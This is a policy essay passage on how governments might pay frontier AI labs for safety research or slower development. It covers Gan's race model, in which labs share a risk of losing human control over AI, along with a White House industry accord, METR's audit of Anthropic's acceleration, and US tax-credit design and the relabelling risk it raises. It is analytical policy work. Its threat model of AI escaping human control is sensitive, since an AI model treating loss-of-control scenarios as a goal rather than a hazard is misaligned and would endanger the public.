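Tsoy's model covers smaller errors that a company can reduce fairly predictably with more training data, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers already want this work and pay for some of it, so subsidising it would mostly fund what companies would do anyway. Customers have much less reason to pay for research on losing control of advanced AI, because most of the victims would be other people. A government that wants to change what labs do should probably subsidise that research, not ordinary product reliability.

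### A model of racing labs

Competition between labs affects *v*, the other side of the allocation condition. A lab that expects the leader to win most of the market will value research compute well above its rental price. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that compete for leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, while 5% goes to safety and the rest to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. A lab that uses half its compute for capability research completes the takeoff period in 18 months.

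The catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI. Keeping a powerful model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each advance. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. At the starting safety share, half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because labs also learn from studying the models they already use.

Slowing down gives labs more time to learn about safety, but it also leaves people exposed to each model for longer. The first effect is larger in Gan's baseline. If labs learned nothing, slowing down would increase the risk.

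The first lab to finish is the most likely to win a commercial prize, but it isn't certain to. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third when all three are tied. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that speeds up therefore endangers its rivals too, but it considers only its own possible loss.

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, the reduction must be at least:

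*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the result is 8.3% a month. Of this, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest, 0.5 from disregard for rivals' losses and 0.25 from impatience.

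If one rule slows every lab equally, no lab falls behind the others, and one of them still wins the prize. The labs then consider each other's losses as well as their own. Together they would accept an extra month of delay to reduce the hazard by only 0.25%, so they would develop AI far more slowly.

Gan then raises the safety share at every lab and compares racing with the pace the labs would choose together.

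| Safety share at every lab | Capability research share when racing | Catastrophe risk when racing | Catastrophe risk at the coordinated pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk from 75.0% to 53.6% when labs race. When labs coordinate on a slower pace, the risk is 5.8% at a 5% share and 4.1% at a 25% share, so most of the drop from 75.0% to 4.1% comes from the slower pace.

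Part of the benefit of extra safety disappears because safer labs race faster. When labs in Gan's model put 25% of their compute into safety, they use all the rest for capability research and leave none for customers. A lab that depends on revenue couldn't do this, but the modeled labs have no income from customers during the takeoff period, so the model probably exaggerates the speed-up. In a separate test, Gan made safety research more productive, and faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the safety gain.

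### How far to trust the numbers

These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18-month period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If the starting risk is 25% instead, coordination reduces it to 3.8%, a benefit of 21 percentage points rather than 69. Gan notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%, although those surveys do not assume such a rapid takeoff.

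The model also cannot show that labs are racing, because Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes labs put 50% of their compute into capability research. If real labs do so for another reason, such as enthusiasm for the technology, removing the contest would slow them less than the model predicts. When the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces the 50% share, because impatience and disregard for rivals' losses already push labs above it.

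Other models differ on when races happen. Fudenberg and Koh, whose work Gan summarises, find that two firms can keep racing indefinitely when the shared risk is low but not when it is high. The coordinated pace in Gan's model is also extremely slow, with labs putting just 0.06% of their compute into capability research and taking 69 months to finish. If the rule could delay them by no more than 12 months, roughly the time a rival might need to catch up, the risk would fall only to 47%.

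That is still lower than the 53.6% from a fivefold increase in safety compute without a speed limit. The ranking is more useful than the exact figures, but it depends on safety knowledge growing with time. Some researchers who doubt that anyone knows how to control advanced models might dispute that assumption.

Gan imposes the higher safety shares on the labs, so the race model can't be used to predict whether a subsidy would produce them. The allocation condition gives a rough estimate of the subsidy needed. At an elasticity of −1, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would require an 80% cut in the opportunity cost of safety compute. If compute is worth its contract price to the lab, an 80% subsidy would be enough. If it is worth three times that price, the government would have to pay $2.40 for each dollar of safety compute the lab bought.

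The 25% subsidy in the worked example would have a much smaller effect. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that raising the safety share to 6.7% at every lab would cut the modelled risk by about three percentage points, while raising it to 5.5% would cut it by less than one.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

A government might find it easier to pay one willing lab to slow down than to restrain the whole industry. Gan tests this by holding one lab at the coordinated pace while the other two respond. The rivals slow down only partly, cutting capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A milder rule that limits capability research to 10% of compute lowers the risk to 68% if one lab follows it and to 52% if all three do.

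If only one of the three labs holds back, the risk of catastrophe falls very little, because the other two keep training more powerful models and a catastrophe at either would affect everyone. The lab that holds back also becomes much less likely to win the race. Under Gan's formula for the contest, its chance drops from 33% to about 17% if it falls a year behind two evenly matched rivals.

This makes it expensive to pay one lab to delay. By Gan's baseline figures, a month's delay costs a lab that delays alone about 2.75% of its expected value, or $27.5 billion for a lab worth $1 trillion. In the version with a 25% starting risk, the contest is weaker and the cost is nearer $6 billion. A lab that shares Gan's view of the danger might accept less, because delay also reduces its chance of losing everything. But even $6 billion is about 40 times the largest refund in Anthropic's worked example,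 which covered six months of safety compute.

If all three labs slowed down together, each would lose only 0.25% of its value per month, or $2.5 billion for a lab worth $1 trillion. In the model, the lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than that loss, so they would accept a common rule without any subsidy. But each lab could then gain by secretly speeding up, so a voluntary pledge would not hold. A government may therefore do more by checking that every lab follows a rule than by paying each one to slow down.

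This argument would be weaker if the rule did not cover all rivals. A purely American rule would not bind Chinese labs, which could gain ground on the labs it did bind. A delay would also be harder for OpenAI, which needs new investors, than for Anthropic or Google.

In Gan's baseline, the risk also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. A subsidy large enough to rescue a failing lab could therefore increase the danger by keeping another competitor in the race. The sums in the worked example are far too small to rescue OpenAI, but a large compute grant or loan guarantee might be enough.

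### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the accord, each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
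- have an internal team check that these controls work
- hire an independent external auditor or evaluator
- have an independent board committee oversee the results

The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as telling companies to press ahead, stay optimistic and police themselves. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

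When Gan applies the race model to the accord, the labs do not slow down, because each still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could still reduce risk by persuading labs to do more safety work or do it better. But the table of safety shares suggests that even if audits raised every lab's share to 25%, more than half of the modelled risk would remain. Turning the four commitments into law would make them binding but would leave each lab free to choose its speed.

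The model leaves out some effects an audit might have. For example, an auditor who found a dangerous flaw might persuade a board to delay a release. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that managers sometimes respond to such evidence. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders may never learn whether an audit has delayed a release.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that such meetings may raise concerns under competition law, which generally bars rivals from agreeing on prices or output. An agreement on the pace of research might face closer scrutiny than one on testing methods, so the companies may need government permission to adopt the kind of rule that works best in the model.

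### Paying for research or for slower development

A safety subsidy can pay a lab to learn more about its models or to develop them more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must go beyond "investing in risk prevention" and improve their models more slowly, so that prevention can keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time.

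Anthropic was still speeding up that autumn. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This fits Gan's prediction that a lab will not slow down much alone. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, because Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, partway through the study, called for the whole industry to slow down.

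The public has to take part of that finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The company let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the company had made redactions. A government that paid labs to slow down would need at least as much access as METR had, and its auditors would have to settle disputed claims about speed that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found hard to interpret.

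Paying for safety research barely slows capability progress. Gan shows in the allocation paper that capability advances on exactly the same schedule if the extra compute is diverted from customers. If it comes from capability research, each percentage point added to the safety share delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months. In the worked example, taking all the extra compute from capability research would delay the end by less than six days with a safety share of 6.7%, and by about a day and a half with 5.5%.

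Even much larger transfers have small effects. If a lab cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its compute, the takeoff period grows from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is short because research has diminishing returns and the lab's total compute keeps growing. To cause a year's delay, a subsidy would have to divert nearly all the compute used for capability research.

Safety research can also speed up AI development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may help it work as a researcher. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. If a lab raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25% by diverting compute from customers, capability would advance about 4% faster at a given level of compute and model ability. A subsidy could reduce this risk by covering only work with little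 commercial use, though officials would struggle to decide which work qualifies.

Safety research can still be worth funding. In the allocation paper, Gan considers a single regulated lab that takes safety compute only from customers and does not respond by racing faster. Devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety reduces the modelled risk from 75% to about 58%. If the lab instead does more of the work early, starting with over a third of its compute, the risk falls to 51% for the same overall loss to customers. Early research helps more because the knowledge protects against every later, more dangerous model. A government with a fixed budget might therefore offer a high subsidy rate now and reduce it over time.

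A safety subsidy could also require labs to publish the safety findings it pays for, so that rivals benefit and no lab falls behind by sharing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Publishing capability findings would affect the race more directly. In Gan's race model, labs that immediately share every capability finding slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because none can get ahead. Real labs would probably publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

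A subsidy for slower development needs a measure other than hours of safety compute, which show that a lab did research but not that it trained its next model more slowly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. In the week when safety used an estimated 6% of Anthropic's research compute, AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A limit on capability compute would therefore cover this growing part of the work, which a limit on the number of human researchers would miss.

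As with a research subsidy, the government could not know what each lab would have done without the payment. A lab paid to delay releases could announce an unrealistically early date, miss it for ordinary technical reasons, and claim the money by saying it had delayed out of caution.

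## Tax credits for safety research

A tax credit can pay for safety research but not for a slower release, because a delay isn't an expense a company can claim. The credit cuts a company's tax bill by a fraction of what it spends on qualifying work. The company picks the projects, and the government needs no new agency, because the United States has offered a research credit since 1981. But most credits help only companies that owe tax. Google and Meta owe a lot, OpenAI almost certainly owes none, and Anthropic may owe little for some years.

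### From a salary to a smaller tax bill

To earn the US research credit, a company must be using experiments based on science or engineering to try to develop a new or improved product, process or piece of software. A team looking for signs of deception inside a model would probably meet these requirements, since it is trying to improve a process that the lab uses.

Other safety work might not qualify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), the credit excludes research done after commercial production starts, quality-control studies, research in the social sciences, and software for a company's internal use unless the regulations allow it. These exclusions could rule out monitoring of a model already on sale, routine tests before each release, and tools for monitoring a lab's own AI agents. The credit also excludes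 research done abroad, so Google gets no US credit for research at DeepMind's London headquarters.

Suppose a lab pays $100 million in salaries to safety researchers in California. Since 2025, companies have again been able to deduct such costs immediately instead of over five years. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the deduction saves a profitable company $21 million. The company can also claim the research credit, which has a headline rate of 20% or 14%, depending on which formula the company chooses. Both formulas exclude a base amount of spending, and the Congressional Research Service estimates an average effective rate of 8.2%, or $8.2 million on these salaries. The company must then reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit, which raises its tax by about $1.7 million, so the credit saves it roughly $6.5 million overall.

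An unprofitable lab saves no tax that year. The deduction increases its loss, which it can set against later profits. Losses made since 2018 never expire, but they can cancel at most 80% of taxable income in any later year. The law also limits how much of its past losses a company can use each year after a big change of ownership, but this limit rises with the company's value, so it would rarely constrain a company worth $850 billion. The lab can carry the credit back one year or forward up to 20. Credits can generally cancel only about 75% of a company's tax bill.

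Together these limits can keep a lab from using a new safety credit until long after it becomes profitable. Suppose a lab with huge past losses makes its first taxable profit, of $10 billion. The losses cancel $8 billion, and the tax on the other $2 billion is $420 million. Credits can cancel about $315 million of that tax. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. If half of it qualified at the average rate, that year's spending produced $786 million of credits, enough to use up the $315 million allowance for two and a half years. Companies use their oldest credits first, so a lab would have to use up years of ordinary research credits before it could use a new safety credit.

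Congress made an exception for start-ups, which can use the research credit against the payroll tax they owe as employers. The credit is worth at most $500,000 a year for up to five years. The company's annual revenue can't exceed $5 million, so OpenAI, which takes in that much in about an hour, doesn't qualify.

### What a delayed credit is worth

A tax credit is worth less the longer a lab has to wait to use it, especially if the lab's investors expect high returns. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a $25 million credit that a lab can use in five years is worth $12.4 million today, about half its face value. If the lab has to wait ten years, the credit is worth $6.2 million today. Managers might value it at even less, because they can't be sure that the lab will ever owe enough tax to use it.

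Five years is a reasonable guess for how long it will take OpenAI to owe income tax, since it expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Anthropic might owe tax sooner. Its operating losses from the start of 2024 to September 2026 total about $12.3 billion, and a lab earning $10 billion a year could use those up in its second profitable year. Its $34 billion accounting charge for 2025 probably doesn't add to its tax losses, since a company generally can't deduct a rise in the value of its own shares. But paying employees in shares could postpone its tax bills, because a company can usually deduct what the shares are worth when employees receive them, and Anthropic's have risen enormously.

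A refundable credit would avoid the wait. If a lab owed too little tax to use the credit, the government would pay it in cash, so OpenAI and Google would get the same $25 million for the same research. But the government would have to pay out the money now, and some of it would go to companies that may never pay much tax.

Congress could also let labs sell their credits, as it did for many clean-energy credits in 2022. A solar developer that owes no tax can sell its credit to a profitable company, which uses it to pay less tax. In late 2023, the solar manufacturer First Solar agreed to sell up to $700 million of credits to Fiserv, a payments company, for 96 cents on the dollar. At that price, a seller gets only 4 cents less per dollar than it would from a cash refund. The sale shows that companies can turn credits into cash at little loss, but it doesn't show how much extra equipment they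 built because of the credits.

A safety credit would probably sell for less than a clean-energy credit. The buyer of a clean-energy credit generally has to repay the government if tax officials later decide that the seller claimed too much. Buyers would find it much harder to check whether $100 million of experiments counted as safety research than to check how many solar panels a factory made, so they would demand a discount or insurance.

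### The rule for rented computers

Compute is a frontier lab's largest cost, and the research credit may not cover most of it. The cost of buying chips generally doesn't qualify. Payments for the right to use someone else's computers can qualify, but The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* describes three conditions set by Treasury regulations from 1989: someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its "primary user".

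In 1986, when many customers shared time on one large computer, Congress kept the rental provision to help small businesses that couldn't afford their own. The regulations never defined "computer" or "primary user". A lab that reserves a whole hall of chips for a training run uses them more than anyone else, so it may fail the last condition even though it owns none of them.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise the rule. The tax scholar Andrew Leahey supported the request in *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). Leahey argued that the Treasury wanted to stop companies from renting their own computers back to themselves, and that reserving a provider's chips is different. Leahey proposed that officials presume a lab is buying a service if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment on its own site. Officials could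 reject the claim if the lab bore the risk that the hardware would lose value.

That last test could work against the labs. Anthropic has promised to pay for much of its computing capacity for years, whether or not it uses it, so it already bears some of an owner's risk. Officials could reasonably treat an hourly cloud rental as a service but a long, non-cancellable equipment lease as closer to a purchase.

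Changing the rule for all research would do little for safety. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $6.6 billion on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers. If all of that were qualifying research, an 8.2% credit would be worth about $540 million. If safety accounted for 6% of that compute, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July, about $32 million of the credit would be for safety research and $508 million for other research. The credit would cut the cost of both by the same percentage, so the lab would have no new reason to move chips from one to the other.

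If Congress reused the existing definition of research expenses for a safety credit, the credit would cover safety researchers' salaries but perhaps not their compute, which OpenAI's superalignment team lacked. Congress could instead count rented compute as a research expense for safety research only. Britain added cloud computing costs to its research tax relief for all fields in April 2023.

### The proposed 25% credit

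Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, published the best-known proposal in early 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give companies a credit of 25% for research in eight areas:

- AI security
- AI safety
- alignment
- transparency
- governance
- bias and fairness
- data privacy
- human–AI collaboration

To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings (redacted where security required) and maintain a public policy on how it manages the risks of its models. The credit would expire after ten years. The group began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The law that Congress passed in July restored the immediate deduction for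 research but left out the safety credit.

The group's explanation of the credit makes its size uncertain. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. A 25% rate gives $10 million, which Haykel describes as income that would be exempt from tax. At a 21% tax rate, that exemption would save only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the research spending, while a credit would save the full $10 million. The larger figure is presumably the intended one, since the memo calls for a 25% credit.

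The memo also doesn't specify which spending earns the 25% credit. Investments must exceed the previous year's baseline, but a lab that spends slightly more than last year could earn the credit on all its spending or only on the increase. Haykel applies the rate to all $40 million, which suggests the first reading, but gives no figure for the previous year's spending.

If only the increase counts, the incentive nearly disappears. An extra dollar of safety research this year earns 25 cents. It also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, so the lab loses 25 cents of credit that it would otherwise have earned a year later. At a 15% discount rate, the lab's gain is:

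*0.25 − 0.25/1.15 = 0.033*

The lasting incentive is therefore about 3.3%, although the headline rate is 25%. It is even smaller for a company with a lower discount rate. At a discount rate of 8%, which might be closer to Google's, the incentive is 1.9%.

| Version of the 25% credit | Lab that owes tax now | Lab that must wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| All safety spending counts | 25.0 cents | 12.4 cents |
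| All safety spending counts, refundable | 25.0 cents | 25.0 cents |
| Only the increase counts | 3.3 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Only the increase counts, refundable | 3.3 cents | 3.3 cents |
| All spending counts, but as exempt income | 5.3 cents | 2.6 cents |

The table shows what a lab gains from one extra dollar of safety research, at a 15% discount rate, if it meets the conditions every year. Refundability matters less than the baseline. A refundable credit only on increases in safety research would be worth far less to OpenAI than an ordinary credit on all of it, even if OpenAI couldn't use the ordinary credit for five years.

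Congress has already made the mistake of tying a research credit to a company's own recent spending. The original credit of 1981 paid 25% of research spending above the company's average for the previous three years, so each extra dollar raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years and reduced the credits for those years. At a 15% discount rate, the credit was worth about 6% of each extra dollar. After criticism, Congress switched in 1989 to a base that depended mainly on a company's revenue and its research spending in the mid-1980s.

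A credit on increases in spending also rewards labs for moving spending between years. A lab that spends $100 million on safety every year receives no credit. If it alternates between $50 million and $150 million, it does the same amount of research but receives $25 million every second year.

The threshold version keeps the 25% incentive but wastes far more money. If a lab spent $100 million last year and $101 million this year, the government would pay $25.25 million for at most $1 million of extra research. A fast-growing lab would pass the threshold without making safety a higher priority. Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupled in a year, so its safety spending could have tripled even while safety's share of the total fell.

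Congress could avoid most of these problems by paying 25% of safety spending above a fixed share of all research spending, such as 5%. A lab that moved a dollar from capability research to safety would earn the full 25 cents every year, and one that kept safety at 5% as it grew would earn nothing. But labs start from different shares, so a single figure would give some a windfall and be too high for others to reach. The credit would also give labs a strong reason to describe more of their research as safety.

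### A wider scheme of rewards and penalties

In their 2026 article *Racing to Safety*, the law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose combining a tax credit for safety research with tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. Their plan would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money for public research on AI safety. An earlier draft also included escalating tax penalties, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025).

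One argument for tax credits is that American politicians will reject rules that appear to slow the country's labs in a race with China, whereas a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research less profitable. This helps politically but limits what the credit can achieve. If capability research stays just as profitable, a lab has no reason to do less of it unless it runs short of chips or people.

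The customer credit would avoid the problem of labs that owe no tax. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, many of which are profitable and could use a credit immediately. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) gives the example of a 10% credit on each token bought from a certified provider. Customers would then prefer certified models, or the lab could raise its prices and keep part of the subsidy.

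The credit would be an expensive way to pay for safety. If all of Anthropic's sales qualified, a 10% credit would cost $1.7 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate, several times what the lab appears to spend on safety compute. The cost would grow with sales even if the lab did no further safety work after it was certified. Cheaper tokens would also increase the use of AI and any risks that come with wider use.

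Taking back past credits after a serious failure would give a lab something to lose, but only as much as it had claimed. A lab that had received $200 million in credits could lose no more than that, even if it caused a disaster that cost $100 billion. OpenAI might not have used any of its credits yet, in which case the government could only cancel them. The threat could also discourage a lab from reporting a failure that officials hadn't noticed. The penalties in the earlier draft would reach further. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed that draft, explains that they included surcharges on companies that released systems with preventable risks, whether or not those companies had claimed a credit.

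### Money or priorities

Arbel argues for a safety credit by comparing safety research with drugs for rare diseases. In 1983, drug companies had plenty of money but spent little on diseases with few patients. The Orphan Drug Act gave them a tax credit for clinical trials of drugs for these diseases, and hundreds of new treatments followed. In Arbel's view, the credit solved a problem of allocation by changing where a rich company spent its next dollar. AI labs also have money, so a credit could persuade a research director to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips to safety research.

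Arbel is right that a shortage of funds can't explain how little the labs spend on safety. Anthropic has far more cash than it seems to spend on safety compute, and OpenAI raised billions while its superalignment team waited for chips. Managers based these choices on what they thought the chips were worth in other uses.

But the large drug companies were profitable as well as rich, so they had tax bills that a credit could reduce. A lab that loses money can have billions in the bank and still owe no tax. Arbel's argument therefore supports a refundable credit, even though it sounds like a reason labs wouldn't need one.

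The credit also has to influence the people who allocate compute. A lab's finance department would claim it after the end of the year, while OpenAI's research managers divided up compute every quarter. If the finance department kept the refund, the safety team's request for chips would look just as expensive to those managers as before. A lab could solve this by charging its safety team 25% less for compute in its internal budget, but the tax credit wouldn't require it to. Even with that discount, managers might give the chips to other teams, because chips can be worth well above their contract price in other uses.

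Orphan drugs could also earn money from sales, which most safety research cannot. The 1983 law gave a company seven years of exclusive sales for an approved orphan drug, and patients or insurers often paid very high prices. *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) found a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common of the rare diseases but a much smaller response for the rarest ones, although the tax credit was the same for both. Companies apparently responded when the credit made a nearly profitable drug profitable, and much less when there were too few patients to pay for the drug afterwards.

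By analogy, a tax credit might do the most for safety research that also helps sell models. Research on losing control of advanced AI is more like a drug for one of the rarest diseases, because few customers would pay for the result. Such research would need a higher credit rate or a payment for success.

A credit could still help safety staff win arguments they now lose. To claim it, a lab would have to record how much compute and researchers' time went to safety each quarter. Those records would have shown whether OpenAI's team was getting anything close to 20%. US tax officials must keep company returns confidential, however, so Congress would have to require labs to publish the totals for outsiders to see them.

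### How companies respond to research credits

Economists have good evidence that research credits increase research at small companies. In 2004, Canada let more small private firms claim a 35% refundable credit instead of a 20% one, on a larger amount of spending. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) compared these firms with others whose credit didn't change, and found that the newly eligible firms raised their research spending by an average of 17%. The elasticity was about −1.5.

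British firms seem to have responded even more. In 2008, the government doubled the size limits for its more generous small-company research relief, which paid cash to firms making losses. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2023) compares firms just below and just above the new limit on assets, which are likely to be similar in other ways. Firms that qualified did much more research, with an elasticity of around −4, and took out more patents for up to seven years afterwards. The patents are useful evidence that the extra research was real, because a firm can't get a patent by relabelling other spending as research.

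The Congressional Research Service reports that estimated elasticities for research in general have also grown, from around −1 in older studies to between −2 and −4 in recent ones. If a lab's safety compute had an elasticity of −4, a refundable 25% credit would raise it from 5% of the lab's total compute to about 16% when compute is worth its contract price, but to only about 7% when compute is worth three times that price.

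Those figures are probably too high for frontier labs. Small firms often lack the cash for good projects, so a refund lets them start work they already wanted to do. Google and Anthropic don't have that problem. OpenAI does need cash, but far more than a safety credit would provide. Neither study included a company like a frontier lab. The Canadian credit applied only to the first few million dollars of a firm's research, and the British firms near the limit had assets of about €86 million.

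A firm in these studies could also expand by hiring people and buying equipment at roughly the market price, whereas a lab with a fixed number of chips has to take chips for safety research from other work. Experienced safety researchers are also scarce. Wages made up about 70% of the spending on which US companies claimed the credit in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service warns that some of a credit may simply raise researchers' pay.

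The Canadian study suggests that labs might respond quickly by paying outside groups to test their models. Firms in the study increased the research they bought from contractors more than their own research payroll, probably because a contract is easier to expand than a permanent team. The existing US credit discourages such contracts a little, since generally only 65% of payments to outside researchers count.

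A tax credit can pay for research that companies have already done. In March 2010, the US Congress set aside $1 billion for biotechnology companies with no more than 250 employees. They could claim half of what they spent on promising new therapies in 2009 and 2010, and those that owed no tax could take the money as a grant. So many companies applied that the government paid at most about $244,000 per project, and a company couldn't know in advance how much it would get. The program also couldn't have changed the research that companies had finished in 2009, before the law existed, though the money was probably welcome after the financial crisis.

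Health experts reviewed each biotech project and certified that it qualified before the tax authority paid, but with thousands of projects, they couldn't look at any of them for long. This kind of review would suit AI better. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a technical agency could examine each large safety project properly. It could also certify the project before the lab started work, which would leave less doubt about whether the project was already under way.

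### Telling safety research from capability research

Relabelling is a serious problem even when qualifying spending is easier to identify than it is in AI. From 2008, China cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for approved high-technology companies whose research spending passed a set share of sales, 3% for the largest firms. Many companies then reported spending just over the threshold. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to show that some of the extra research was real. But administrative costs fell at the same firms, which suggests that they relabelled some of those costs as research. Using a model, the researchers estimate that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of reported research.

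The study also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common, because a firm that relabels has nothing to gain from going far past the threshold. This is a point in favour of the threshold version of the American proposal, though it would work only if the threshold were higher than labs would reach without the credit.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 24% of the cost of the small-company relief in 2020–21, but less than 4% of the cost of the credit used mainly by large companies. Large companies have professional tax departments and face closer checks, so outright fraud at a frontier lab is unlikely. The greater risk is that a lab makes a questionable claim that its lawyers can defend.

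Meta has told US tax officials that its AI data centres are experimental "pilot models", according to a letter from seven senators described in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026). The senators say research credits cut Meta's tax by $6.6 billion from 2023 to 2025, and they want to know how much of that came from chips and other data-centre equipment. The 2025 credit alone was worth $3.9 billion, according to *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026). Meta says the facilities require real experimentation.

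ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* reports that Meta is also in a long dispute with tax officials over whether more than $4 billion of pay to Mark Zuckerberg counts as research spending. ITEP is a think tank that campaigns against corporate tax breaks, and Meta may still win both cases. Even so, they show that a profitable AI company will claim a research credit on a very broad reading of the law, and that officials can spend years contesting the claim.

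Arbel doubts that labs would go to much trouble to misuse a safety credit. He argues that they already spend as much as they want on capability research, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy into it would be irrational and could damage their reputations. But a lab could misuse the credit without diverting anything, by continuing the same research and relabelling more of it as safety, which would take only some accountants' time.

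A lab could gain a lot by relabelling capability research as safety research, because it does far more of the former. If safety was 6% of Anthropic's non-customer compute in the first half of 2026, about $6.2 billion went to everything else. With a 25% refundable credit, relabelling 5% of that as safety would bring in $77 million. The lab would have to spend about $310 million on real safety research to get the same amount.

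An auditor would also find plenty of work that legitimately belongs in both categories, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. The eight areas in the American proposal would cover a lot of this work. "Human–AI collaboration", for example, could include designing a better chat window.

Test scores are not much help in identifying safety research. Arbel accepts that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a lab could improve its score just by training a more capable model. His earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), proposes relying on detailed records and on tax officials' long experience of checking research claims. That experience is in checking whether a project was research at all, which doesn't help much in determining what the research was for. Narotzki notes that officials may lack the technical knowledge to judge this.

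A narrow list of activities would be easier to check than a lab's purpose. Congress could cover tests for dangerous abilities, research on detecting deception, methods for supervising AI agents, and protection of model files, and exclude training runs for models that will be sold. This would leave out some valuable training that makes models safer, but customers already pay for much of that. The exclusion would therefore save more in credits for work labs would do anyway than it would lose in safety work.

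Records made before the work starts would be more convincing than a description written at tax time. When researchers request chips, they could state what the experiment is meant to find out and which budget it belongs to. An auditor could then pick a few hundred computing jobs at random, read the code and results, and ask the researchers how they used the results. If an experiment labelled as safety research mainly changed the next commercial model, the auditor could reject it and reduce the whole claim in proportion.

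Labs don't seem to keep such records yet. Anthropic's 6% estimate covered only one week, and a credit would need reliable records for the whole year. Checking them would also take more access than a tax inspector usually gets, probably closer to what METR had at Anthropic.

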